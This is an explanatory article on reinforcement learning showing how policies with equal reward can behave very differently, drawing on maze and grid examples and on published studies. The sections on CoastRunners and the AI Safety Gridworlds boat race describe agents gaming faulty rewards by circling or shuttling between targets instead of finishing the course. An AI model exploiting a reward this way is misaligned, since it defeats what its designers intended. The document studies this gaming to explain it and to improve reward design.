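# Why one high-scoring reinforcement-learning policy is often not enough, and how differently policies with the same reward behave

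## Policies, rewards and what counts as equal performance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on (a game, a simulated body, a building) is its environment. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns a number, the reward, to what just happened. In the basic setting, the reward is the agent's only feedback on how well it is doing.

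An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Barto's handbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy as a function, often written π, that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. If the policy puts all the probability on one action in a state, the agent always does the same thing in that state. If it spreads the probability over several actions, the agent acts partly at random. In most current systems, a neural network computes the function.

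In a hypothetical maze with one entrance and one exit, the passage forks just inside the entrance into a left and a right corridor. The route from entrance to exit takes 15 steps through either corridor. The state is the square the agent is on, and the actions are moves in the four directions. The reward is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the exit or after 100 steps.

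The return is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode. Often researchers discount it, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward that arrives after k steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A worked example in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, applies exactly to the maze. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. So a policy that always goes left (Left) earns 0.86, and so does its mirror image (Right). No policy can earn more, and the reward function gives no reason to choose one of these two over the other.

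Training starts from a policy that acts roughly at random. The algorithm runs the policy for many episodes and repeatedly adjusts the network towards actions that led to higher returns. A training run is one such process from start to finish, and the random seed is the number that fixes its chance events, such as the network's initial weights and the agent's early random actions. Training with one seed may produce Left, and with another, Right. Each is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it. For example, if Left has never learned to get through the right-hand corridor, going right slightly more often at the fork only lowers its return.

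Now suppose a wall blocks the right corridor. Left still earns 0.86, but Right walks to the wall and pushes against it until the episode ends, earning a return of 0. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their training scores, which were identical.

(A cleverer single policy could cope. Suppose it goes right, remembers any wall it meets, walks back and tries the left corridor. If the bricks stand 7 steps in, the whole trip takes 29 steps and earns about 0.75. But in the open maze this policy takes exactly the same steps as Right and earns exactly the same return, so training in the open maze does nothing to produce the detour.)

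### How equal is equal

Exact ties are common in toy mazes and rare elsewhere, so researchers usually speak of near-optimal policies. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, require every policy in their set to satisfy

$$R(\pi) \ge R(\pi^*) - \varepsilon$$

where R is the expected return (the average over chance events), π* is the best possible policy and ε is a margin that the experimenter picks. Add to the maze a winding third route of 17 steps. Its return falls short of the best by a little under 0.02. With a margin of 0.05 the maze has three near-optimal routes, and with a margin of 0.01 it has two. If the experimenter drops discounting altogether, even an agent that dawdles for 90 steps before finding the exit earns a perfect 1. How many equally good policies a task has is therefore partly a fact about the task and partly a consequence of settings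 that somebody chose.

On a hard task, nobody knows the best possible return. Kumar and colleagues therefore first train an ordinary agent and treat the highest return it achieves as the optimum. This is a sensible workaround, but "near-optimal" then means close to the best return that one standard method found.

The difference between two policies can also be defined in more than one way. *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient* (Masood and Doshi-Velez, 2019) compares the trajectories that two policies produce, where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode. A coarser comparison uses state occupancy, or how often a policy visits each state. Left and Right share only the squares at the entrance and the exit, so they are far apart on either comparison. A diversity measure is a formula that turns such a comparison into a score. Researchers have proposed several, and their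 scores do not always match one another or the judgment of a person watching.

### The claim and where it comes from

Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) write that "policies trained under the same reward function can exhibit significantly different behaviors", and that finding a single high-performing solution may not be enough in various applications. Their paper, *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, presents an algorithm for finding several strategies for one task.

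They cite two works for the claim that behaviour differs, a 2016 OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about an agent in a boat-racing game and a 2022 paper by Siqi Liu and colleagues on simulated humanoid football. They cite three more for the claim that one solution is not enough. Antoine Cully and colleagues (2015) worked on robots that adapt to damage, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues (2019) worked on an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, and Kumar and colleagues gave agents a few trial episodes to adapt to a changed environment.

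In the abstract of the same paper, Fu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that "policies with similar rewards may have substantially different behaviors". Two agents can share a reward function and still behave differently simply because one has barely learned to stand and the other runs well. But if two agents with the same *score* behave differently, the score cannot tell them apart. Evidence that agents with the same reward function behave differently does not establish that agents with the same score do.

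Before 2023, Masood and Doshi-Velez had already observed that standard methods aim to master one way of solving a task, although several near-optimal policies may exist. Lin, Huang and Tu (2023), in *Diverse Policies Converge in Reward-free Markov Decision Processes*, likewise describe traditional algorithms as designed mainly to find a single optimal solution.

Researchers disagree about how much reward a policy may give up to be different. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, maximise diversity only among policies that remain near-optimal. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, say that their method "fully accepts sub-optimal strategies", because a strict minimum reward may exclude strategies whose rewards are on a different scale. The sets of policies they seek can therefore include some that are clearly worse at the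 task and that a near-optimality rule would exclude.

### Three grades of evidence

It helps to sort the evidence by what was equal and what was not.

Grade 1 covers policies with the same reward function but unequal scores. In the maze, Left and a policy that never leaves the entrance are a trivial example. In the walking experiments of Fu and colleagues, one version of their method produced four humanoid policies with average returns ranging from about 4,860 down to about 2,330. Such results show that training on one reward function can produce different policies. They do not show that scores can miss differences between policies, because the returns alone distinguish the best of these policies from the worst.

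The evidence reaches grade 2 when policies have nearly equal scores but behave differently, as Left and Right do while both corridors are open. On the harder of two StarCraft maps, Fu and colleagues report four policies that won between 96.9% and 100% of their games, and their plots of where the units went show different ways of winning. However, a win rate is capped at 100% and counts a narrow win the same as an easy one, so policies with equal win rates might differ on a finer score.

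This level of evidence can matter even if the environment never changes. Masood and Doshi-Velez, whose tests include a healthcare task, want domain experts to be able to look through the reasonable solutions. A choice among policies with equal reward is much more useful when the reward leaves out something the experts care about than when the reward is complete, in which case either corridor is fine.

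At grade 3, policies that score almost equally in training also get unequal results elsewhere, as Left and Right do after the bricks go up. In another example, Kumar and colleagues trained five behaviours for a simulated running robot that must reach a target. They then pushed on one of its joints for a few time steps early in the episode, with a force that had never occurred in training. The returns are negative, so values nearer to zero are better.

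| Force on the joint | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 | Behaviour 4 | Behaviour 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in training) | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 100 | −89 | −93 | −88 | −108 | −84 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |

The best and worst of the five behaviours are 61 points apart in training and more than 1,000 apart under a force of 300. Rank in training also poorly predicts rank under stress. Behaviour 5 is the best in training but the second worst at a force of 300, while behaviour 3 is the worst in training but the best at 500. Whether training scores of −133 and −72 count as nearly equal depends on the margin, but behaviours 4 and 5 are only 5 points apart in training and about 800 apart at a force of 300. Five behaviours on one task are a small sample.

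A set of near-optimal policies helps only with some changes to the environment. Kumar and colleagues require that the best policy in the changed environment scored within a margin ε of the best in the original one, and that it produces the same trajectories in both. Bricking up the right corridor meets both conditions, because Left was already optimal and follows the same path as before. If both corridors were bricked up instead, leaving only a 60-step tunnel, a search restricted to near-optimal policies would already have discarded the one policy that still worked, because the tunnel earned only about 0.55 in the original maze, far below the optimal 0.86. The dispute over sub-optimal strategies therefore has some practical importance.

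### One network, several behaviours

"One policy" can mean one network or one way of doing the task. The claim that one high-scoring policy is often not enough is about ways of doing the task, and a single network can hold several of them.

The usual way to store several policies in one network is to give it an extra input, called a code and often written z, along with the state. The network then computes π(a | s, z), the probability of action a in state s given that code. Kumar and colleagues draw one code at random at the start of each training episode and hold it fixed until the end, so that each code comes to produce one consistent behaviour. When the environment changes, they run each code for one episode and keep whichever scored highest. In the maze, the agent might go left with code 1 and right with code 2, so the single network counts as two solutions for the claim that one is often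 not enough. After the bricks go up, the agent needs two trial episodes to find the better code, and from then on it earns 0.86 every time.

A policy can also mix behaviours without any code, by acting at random. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for a single policy that puts probability on every correct action when there are several. This is useful because the objective may be uncertain, people may differ over what a good action is (a query can have more than one valid answer), and a flexible policy leaves more room for later fine-tuning, for instance to one user's preferences. In the maze, such a policy would choose either corridor with equal probability at the fork. It can take both routes, but without memory or further training it cannot settle on the one that works. With the right corridor bricked up, it gets stuck in half its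 episodes and averages 0.43.

In the multi-agent games that Fu and colleagues use, a solution is a strategy for the whole team. All the players on a team share one network, which takes the player's identity as an input. The players may do quite different things, but a network that plays eleven roles in one plan of attack still contains only one solution.

Giving a policy several codes does not guarantee that it will learn several behaviours. Kumar and colleagues gave six codes to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards some randomness in its actions, and trained it to cross an empty square arena from one corner to the opposite one. Nearly all the resulting paths ran straight to the goal. Their own method, which also used six codes but added a reward for making them distinguishable, produced distinct routes.

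## Why one reward function allows many policies, and how training picks one

Ties like the one between two equally long corridors follow from the way reinforcement learning defines the best policy. A designer doesn't have to put them into the maze on purpose, and even an empty grid has thousands of them.

### One best value, many best policies

The optimal value of a state s, written V*(s), is the highest expected return that any policy can earn from s onwards. A set of numbers has at most one maximum, so each state has only one optimal value. If every action has a predictable result, the values satisfy

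$$V^*(s) = \max_a \; \gamma\,[\,r(s_a) + V^*(s_a)\,]$$

where $s_a$ is the state that action a leads to and $r(s_a)$ is the reward for arriving there. A policy that takes a maximising action in every state is optimal. Several actions may attain the same maximum, and then the policy can take any of them, or mix them in any proportion.

Suppose an agent starts in the bottom left corner of an empty 5 by 5 grid. It can move in four directions and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the top right corner. The shortest routes take 8 moves, 4 to the right and 4 up, in any order. There are 70 such routes, and with γ = 0.99 each earns a return of 0.99⁸, or about 0.92.

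In the 16 squares below the top row and to the left of the last column, moving right and moving up are equally good. In the other 8 squares, excluding the goal, only one move is best. A deterministic policy always makes the same move in a given square. With two possible moves in each of the 16 squares, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 optimal deterministic policies, all with the same return.

From the starting corner, those policies trace only 70 different paths, so many of them behave identically. For example, a policy that runs along the bottom edge passes through only 4 of the 16 squares with a free choice. It never uses its choices in the other 12, so 4,096 policies share that path. If a policy only has to be optimal from the starting corner, it can do anything in the squares it never visits, which raises the count to about 300 billion policies but leaves the number of paths at 70. The unused choices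 matter when something pushes the agent off its path or when it starts from another square.

### The shape of a tie

State occupancy makes the same point for tasks that are too large to count. The discounted occupancy of a state s under a policy π is

$$d_\pi(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s)$$

where P is the probability that the agent is in s after t steps. The return is then a weighted sum:

$$R(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, r(s)$$

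(If the reward also depends on the action, the same formula works with a count for each state-action pair.) In the grid, the occupancy is a list of 25 numbers and the return is a single number. Since the reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, only the goal's entry affects the return, so two policies can differ in any of the other 24 entries and still have the same return.

If an agent flips a coin at the start of each episode to choose between two policies, its occupancy is the average of theirs. An ordinary policy can match that occupancy without the coin by taking each action in a state as often as the coin-flipping agent does there. So the set of possible occupancies is convex, meaning it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members.

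The policies that earn a given return c all satisfy one linear equation, $\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, r(s) = c$, so they form a flat slice through the convex set. When c is the best possible return, the slice only touches the edge of the set. In the grid, this slice has 70 corners, one for each shortest path, and 16 dimensions, one for each square with a free choice. Infinitely many randomised policies lie between the corners, all optimal.

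A tiny change to the reward can break the tie between these paths. Suppose each square gets its own random bonus between 0 and 0.001. One path is then almost certainly better than the other 69. But two shortest paths share their first and last squares and can differ in at most seven others, so all 70 returns are still within 0.007 of one another. If we count any path within 0.01 of the best return as near-optimal, all 70 still qualify. A learning algorithm that estimates returns from noisy samples can easily miss a difference of 0.007, so the claim that a reward leaves behaviour open still holds for near-optimal policies.

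### How chance picks a winner

In deep learning, people usually care much more about how well a trained network performs than about which solution it found. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022) attributes this attitude to a consensus that most local optima are nearly as good as the best one. The paper suggests that this attitude can mislead in reinforcement learning, where different local optima can be substantially different strategies.

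The smallest case in which training has to settle on something is a single choice between two actions, A and B, that both pay 1. A softmax policy keeps a preference θ for each action and turns the preferences into probabilities:

$$\pi(A) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}$$

Both preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The simplest policy-gradient algorithm samples an action a, observes the reward r and updates the preferences:

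$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)$$

Here α is the step size and b is the baseline, which the algorithm subtracts from the reward. With two actions, the gradient raises the preference for the sampled action by 1 − π(a) and lowers the other preference by the same amount.

If α = 1, b = 0, and the first sample happens to be A, the preference for A rises to 0.5, the preference for B falls to −0.5, and the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.73, although A is no better than B. A is now more likely to come up next, and if it does, its probability rises to 0.82. If B comes up instead, the probability of A falls to 0.39.

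These two possible updates cancel on average, so training doesn't consistently push the policy towards A. But the gap between the preferences changes randomly, and its mean square grows with each update. The policy therefore tends to end up strongly favouring one action, and which one depends on the random seed. With a baseline of 1, r − b is zero, so the policy stays at 0.50.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this self-reinforcing pattern "committal behaviour". A low baseline makes r − b positive for most samples, so the update raises the probability of whatever the agent just did, good or bad. They demonstrated this with two actions that give rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of −1, and the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger updates after rare actions. Out of 100 runs of 200 steps each, 5%, 14% or 22% settled on the action with zero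 reward, depending on the step size, with larger steps giving higher percentages. They also proved that, with a fixed negative baseline, there is a positive chance that the agent picks the worse action forever. Since luck can make an agent settle on a worse action, it can also determine which of two equally rewarded actions the agent settles on.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), a follow-up to this line of work, shows that using the policy's own expected return as the baseline can ensure that the natural policy gradient reaches an optimal policy. If there are several optimal policies, this guarantee doesn't determine which one training reaches.

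Tasks with more than one step have another source of commitment that no baseline removes. In the maze of the previous section, the two corridors are equally good only for an agent that has mastered both. Suppose that, partway through training, the agent reaches the exit in 40% of the episodes in which it goes left and 10% of those in which it goes right. Going left then earns more reward on average, so the algorithm is correct to favour it. As a result, the agent gets more practice in the left corridor and less in the right one.

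### When the training method decides

Both chance and the training method affect which policy training picks. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) analyses a problem simple enough to calculate the method's contribution. A controller (the control-theory word for a policy) has to bring a system to rest at zero, and the penalty is the squared distance from zero, added up over time. In the usual version, the controller is also penalised for effort, and the training episodes start from a wide enough range of states. Exactly one controller is then best, so some tasks have no ties.

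Razin and colleagues removed the penalty on control effort and started training episodes only from states that span some of the directions in the state space. Infinitely many controllers then minimize the training objective. They all respond identically to the starting states used in training, but may respond in any way to the directions those states leave out.

Training starts from a controller that does nothing, so the solution it reaches depends on where the system goes without control. For example, a point on a map might always start east of its target. If the uncontrolled point stays still, training never encounters a point to the north, and the finished controller does nothing there. If the point instead hops between east and north, the early episodes visit both positions, so training also improves the response to the north, although no episode began there. Razin and colleagues prove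 that without enough of this exploration, training does not transfer to new starting states. They also construct a system with perfect transfer and prove that randomly generated systems give some transfer on average.

Even a perfect score on the training states may give no information about how a policy performs from other starting states. The proofs cover only linear systems, but experiments with neural networks and non-linear systems showed the same phenomenon.

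### What repeated training runs show

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested how much the seed matters. They trained HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, ten times with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, and changed only the seed between runs. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016).

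Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will show a larger difference between the groups than others, so the p-value is better read as an illustration than as a precise measurement. More importantly, Henderson and colleagues measured returns, and the returns differed, so this is grade 1 evidence.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that all the deep reinforcement learning papers in Henderson and colleagues' review, including their own, used five seeds or fewer. Researchers at the time usually averaged the scores over those runs, which made differences in behaviour easy to overlook because an average score doesn't show how each policy behaves.

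A policy can also keep changing within a single run long after its score has levelled off. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. Across 15 Atari games, with three seeds each, a single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for a quite different one. When they asked over 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000, but the right answer was about one.

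Late in training, when performance had stopped improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. In Pong, the policy was arguably optimal by then. The policy a run produces therefore depends partly on when training stops.

Schaul and colleagues found that most of the changes were between buttons that do different things. Churn fell substantially when they used a method that widens the gap between the best action's estimated value and the next best, which is consistent with the idea that near-ties make the choice of action easy to change. It also fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. However, these percentages count changes of action and probably overstate the changes in behaviour that a spectator would notice, since an agent that moves its paddle one frame earlier has changed its policy but not its strategy.

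Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, come closer to comparing policies with the same score. They trained simulated bodies with three popular algorithms, using 20 seeds per algorithm and saving 10 checkpoints from each run, giving 600 policies. They applied 1,000 separate training updates to each policy, each time starting from the original, and measured the return after each update. The simulator was deterministic, so any variation came from the updates.

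Policies with similar average returns differed widely in how much a single update changed their return. For some, nearly every update left the return about the same, while for others, up to roughly 10% of updates cut it to less than half its usual level. Rahn and colleagues traced these failures to sudden missteps. An updated policy would move almost exactly like a nearby successful policy, collecting reward at the same rate, until it stumbled and either fell or got stuck. In one pair of hopping robots with similar returns, the more fragile policy moved in a visibly different way.

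This is grade 2 evidence because the policies had similar average scores but behaved differently. It is also close to grade 3, except that the disturbance here is a small change to the policy's own network rather than a change in the world, such as a blocked corridor. Rahn and colleagues suggest that policies with less spread may also cope better with unexpected disturbances after deployment, but they offer this as an intuition.

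Their experiment on blending networks is more directly relevant to how training picks a policy. They gradually blended the weights of one policy's network into another's, testing 100 blends per pair. In each environment, they used 500 pairs from the same run and 500 from different runs. When both policies came from the same run, the return almost never collapsed, even if hundreds of thousands of updates separated them. Blends of policies from different runs often went through long stretches of very poor performance.

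Rahn and colleagues hypothesise that each run specialises in one family of behaviours. If that is correct, training for longer will mostly refine the family that a run already has, and finding another one requires a new run or a deliberate search. (There is no conflict with the convex set of occupancies. An agent that flips a coin between two good policies is still good. An agent whose weights are halfway between those of two networks is a third policy, and may be able to do neither thing.)

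The choice of algorithm also affects which policy training produces. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares the popular algorithm PPO with evolution strategies, which try many randomly altered copies of a network and move its weights towards those of the copies that score well. Among policies that had solved their task, those from evolution strategies tolerated random weight changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as those from PPO did before half of the altered copies failed. The exact ratio depended on the definition of failure. A policy counted as having solved its task if its score passed a threshold, so the policies compared did not necessarily have equal scores.

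### Why not put the difference in the reward?

When two policies earn the same score but behave differently, one view is that the difference is either unimportant or a sign that the designer left something out of the reward. If one robot stumbles more than another, for example, the designer could penalize stumbling. This view has considerable merit, because a designer can make any single deterministic policy the best one by giving a reward of −1 for every action that differs from that policy's choice, and 0 otherwise. The policy then earns 0, and any policy that departs from it along the way earns less.

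Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tried a more useful version in a small grid with a goal, a fire and slippery floors. They chose two very cautious policies as acceptable, and an algorithm computed a reward that made both optimal. Over 50 runs, an ordinary learning agent with this reward quickly learned one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, agents settled on slightly different policies. So changing the reward can work well when designers know exactly which behaviour they want, but they have to specify that behaviour first.

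A designer who knows only roughly what is desirable might add a bonus, which can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the 5-by-5 grid pays an extra 0.1 for every move towards the goal. An agent that walks straight to the goal now earns about 1.7, while one that never reaches it but steps forwards and backwards until the episode times out after 100 steps earns about 3.2.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the kind of bonus that avoids this. It assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state and pays the difference on each move from s to s′:

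$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With such a bonus, a step backwards loses the reward that the step forwards gained, up to discounting. Over an episode the terms cancel in pairs, leaving an amount that depends only on the starting state, provided that Φ is zero wherever an episode can end. Every policy's return shifts by this same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further knowledge of the environment.

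A bonus that is guaranteed not to spoil the task is also guaranteed to leave all 70 paths tied, but it may still affect which one training finds, much as a different starting point would. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that, for several algorithms that learn action values, adding such a bonus produces the same updates as starting from different initial estimates.

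There are also goals that no Markov reward, one that depends only on the current state and action, can express. One example from Abel and colleagues is an agent in a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No Markov reward makes the four policies "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down" better than all other policies.

A smaller example from the same paper shows why. An agent passes through two states and must choose action 1 in one of them and action 2 in the other, in either order. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the choice does not affect where the agent goes next. The return is then the reward for the first choice plus the discounted reward for the second. If "1 then 2" and "2 then 1" both earn the maximum return M, their returns add up to 2M. But "1 then 1" and "2 then 2" together use the same four rewards, so their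 returns also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both must equal M. Any reward that makes the two wanted policies optimal therefore also makes the two unwanted ones optimal.

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny random environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and computed how often a suitable reward existed. Under nearly all conditions, only some of the sets had such a reward, and sets whose policies differed more from one another had one less often. A reward could express more sets when the acceptable policies only had to be near-optimal and better than every unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may not hold in general.

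*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) disputes another of their examples, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so no reward can rank one above the other. It defines a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they produce, and these two policies produce the same outcomes. That objection seems right as long as the environment stays the same. If something later pushes the agent into the unreached state, the policies do produce different outcomes, and a designer could reasonably have cared about that in advance. Another response is to use several rewards at once. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a reward consisting of several numbers can single out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

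The objection still holds when the missing consideration is known and concerns one policy at a time. For example, a robot that must not stumble should be trained with a penalty for stumbling. But nobody can write a penalty for choosing the wrong corridor before they know which corridor will be blocked. Similarly, Abel and colleagues show that a designer's goal may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. If a designer wants both routes available, that requirement applies to a set of policies, and a reward for one policy's states and actions does not measure it. Methods that search for such sets add a term that compares policies with each other.

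### Letting randomness decide openly

Instead of leaving the choice to the seed, a designer can add a preference for randomness to the objective. This is entropy regularisation. The entropy of a policy in a state,

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The algorithm then maximises the return plus τ times the entropy, where τ is a weight that the designer picks.

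For a single choice, the best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{r(a)/\tau}$. If A and B both give a reward of 1, the only optimal policy chooses each with probability 50%. Without the entropy term, any split between them would be optimal.

It also spreads probability across actions with nearly equal rewards, by an amount that depends on τ. If action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0.99, the policy takes A 52.5% of the time with τ = 0.1, and more than 99.99% of the time with τ = 0.001. In choosing τ, the designer decides how close two rewards must be for the agent to treat the actions as interchangeable.

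In the 5-by-5 grid, the selected policy depends on how the objective counts entropy. One natural policy moves right or up with equal probability in each of the 16 free squares. The path along the bottom edge then has a probability of 1 in 16, because it has only four free choices, while a path that stays in the interior as long as possible has a probability of 1 in 128. But if the objective adds up entropy over the whole episode without discounting, and τ is small enough that taking extra steps does not improve the objective, the best policy makes all 70 paths equally likely. It therefore favours moves to squares with more remaining paths. One square to the right of the start, it goes up 57% of the time and right 43%.

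Even without an entropy term, some algorithms may favour random policies. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) studies a simple algorithm in which one component estimates action values and another uses those estimates to adjust the policy. The paper proves that, with high probability, the policy stays within a fixed distance of the one that mixes evenly among the best actions in each state. The algorithm collects a great deal of experience before each small adjustment, so luck mostly averages out, unlike in the two-action example, where a few lucky samples produced a strong preference.

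The guarantee is also loose. The distance, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, can be as large as ln k + 1/(1 − γ)², where k is the number of actions. With four actions and γ = 0.99, this limit is about 10,001, which would allow a policy to take one of two equally good actions almost every time.

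## Boat racing and other single-player video games

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. As Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games.

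The agent learned to circle in a secluded lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, instead of finishing the race. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way around the course. The agent still scored more than is possible by completing the course normally, and on average 20% more than human players.

### When circling beats finishing

This can happen with the following invented numbers. Suppose the course has 40 targets worth 10 points each and takes 80 seconds. A boat that finishes scores 400 points, and the episode ends. A boat that stays in the lagoon hits three targets every 5 seconds, or 6 points per second, and passes 400 points after 67 seconds. If the game allows 80 seconds, the lagoon boat scores 480 points, 20% more than the boat that finished.

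In general, circling beats finishing when

$$\frac{p}{c}\,T > F$$

where p is the number of points per circle, c is the number of seconds per circle, T is the time allowed and F is the score for finishing. If the targets take 10 seconds to reappear, circling earns only 3 points per second, or 240 points in 80 seconds. But the finisher's score stops at 400 while the other boat's score keeps growing, so circling still wins if the game lasts more than 133 seconds.

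Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best, even when the reward function stays the same. Suppose this slower circling can go on forever and earns points at a steady rate. With γ = 0.98 per second, finishing is worth about 200 points and circling is worth 150. With γ = 0.99, finishing is worth about 276 and circling is worth 300.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the same trap in games that reward a player for collecting items that reappear along a path.

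The CoastRunners post, which Fu and colleagues cite for their claim that behaviour differs, is weaker evidence than it may seem. It describes one trained agent and compares it with people, many of whom were presumably trying to win the race. Circling also scored more than any normal finish, so an algorithm that maximises the score should choose it. This is grade 1 evidence (same reward function, unequal scores), and it mainly shows that the reward function was faulty.

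Clark and Amodei suggest several remedies, including learning from human demonstrations, asking people to judge the agent's episodes, and training on many similar games so that the agent can infer that racing games are usually about finishing. They warn that the last remedy could also fail, because an agent trained on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road is unimportant where the stakes are higher.

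### How people end up with faulty rewards

People who know reinforcement learning make similar mistakes in much simpler games. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in the field, over half of them PhD students, design a reward for a small grid game.

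This game has food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It can only eat when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have worked. Yet 97% of participants chose something more elaborate, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one in at least some layouts. One participant chose these values:

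| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy with these rewards is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. Drinking earns a small reward on most steps, while a trip to the food risks a run of −1s if the agent becomes thirsty on the way. This happens even though each reward looks sensible on its own, with the highest for the best situation and the lowest for the worst.

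Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose rewards by judging how good each situation was, while only about 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. CoastRunners has the same problem, because hitting a target is usually a sign that a player is racing well, but the total number of hits is a poor measure of racing.

The study also included experiments without participants, in which the same reward function could lead to very different results under different training settings. With one reward function, agents accumulated about 94,000 hunger-free steps over training when γ was 0.8, but about 13,000 when it was 0.99. This is again grade 1 evidence, because the agents' results differed greatly. The study used only one game and hour-long sessions, so the percentages may not carry over to professional projects.

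### A smaller boat race with an exact tie

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small games for testing whether agents behave as intended. One of them, the boat race, is a miniature version of the CoastRunners problem. Each game has a reward function that the agent learns from and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers want. With some tuning, two standard agents learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden measure in games where it differed from the reward. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that such a test can seem unfair because it judges an agent on something the agent never observes.

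The boat race takes place on a ring of eight squares, with four corner squares and an arrow square in the middle of each side. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a version that lasts 20 steps. The agent starts in the top left corner, gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow square moving clockwise, and loses 1 point on every step.

A boat that laps the track enters an arrow square on every other step, so its rewards alternate between +2 and −1, starting with +2, for a total of 10. A boat that moves back and forth between the corner and the first arrow square gets exactly the same sequence of rewards, so no time limit or discount factor can favour either behaviour. Unlike CoastRunners, the small boat race therefore has an exact tie between lapping the track, which the designers want, and a behaviour they don't want.

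A deterministic policy chooses one of four moves in each of the eight squares, which gives 65,536 policies. Of these, 4,370 earn the maximum of 10 points, but only one of them completes laps. The rest go back and forth over one of the four arrow squares, and 4,096 of them never get past the first. As in the empty 5-by-5 grid, most of them differ only in the moves they choose for squares they never visit. An agent that has learned two correct moves already earns the maximum, so learning the other six would not increase its reward.

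This is the clearest form of grade 2 evidence, although it comes from counting policies rather than training agents. A designer could break the tie by rewarding completed laps.

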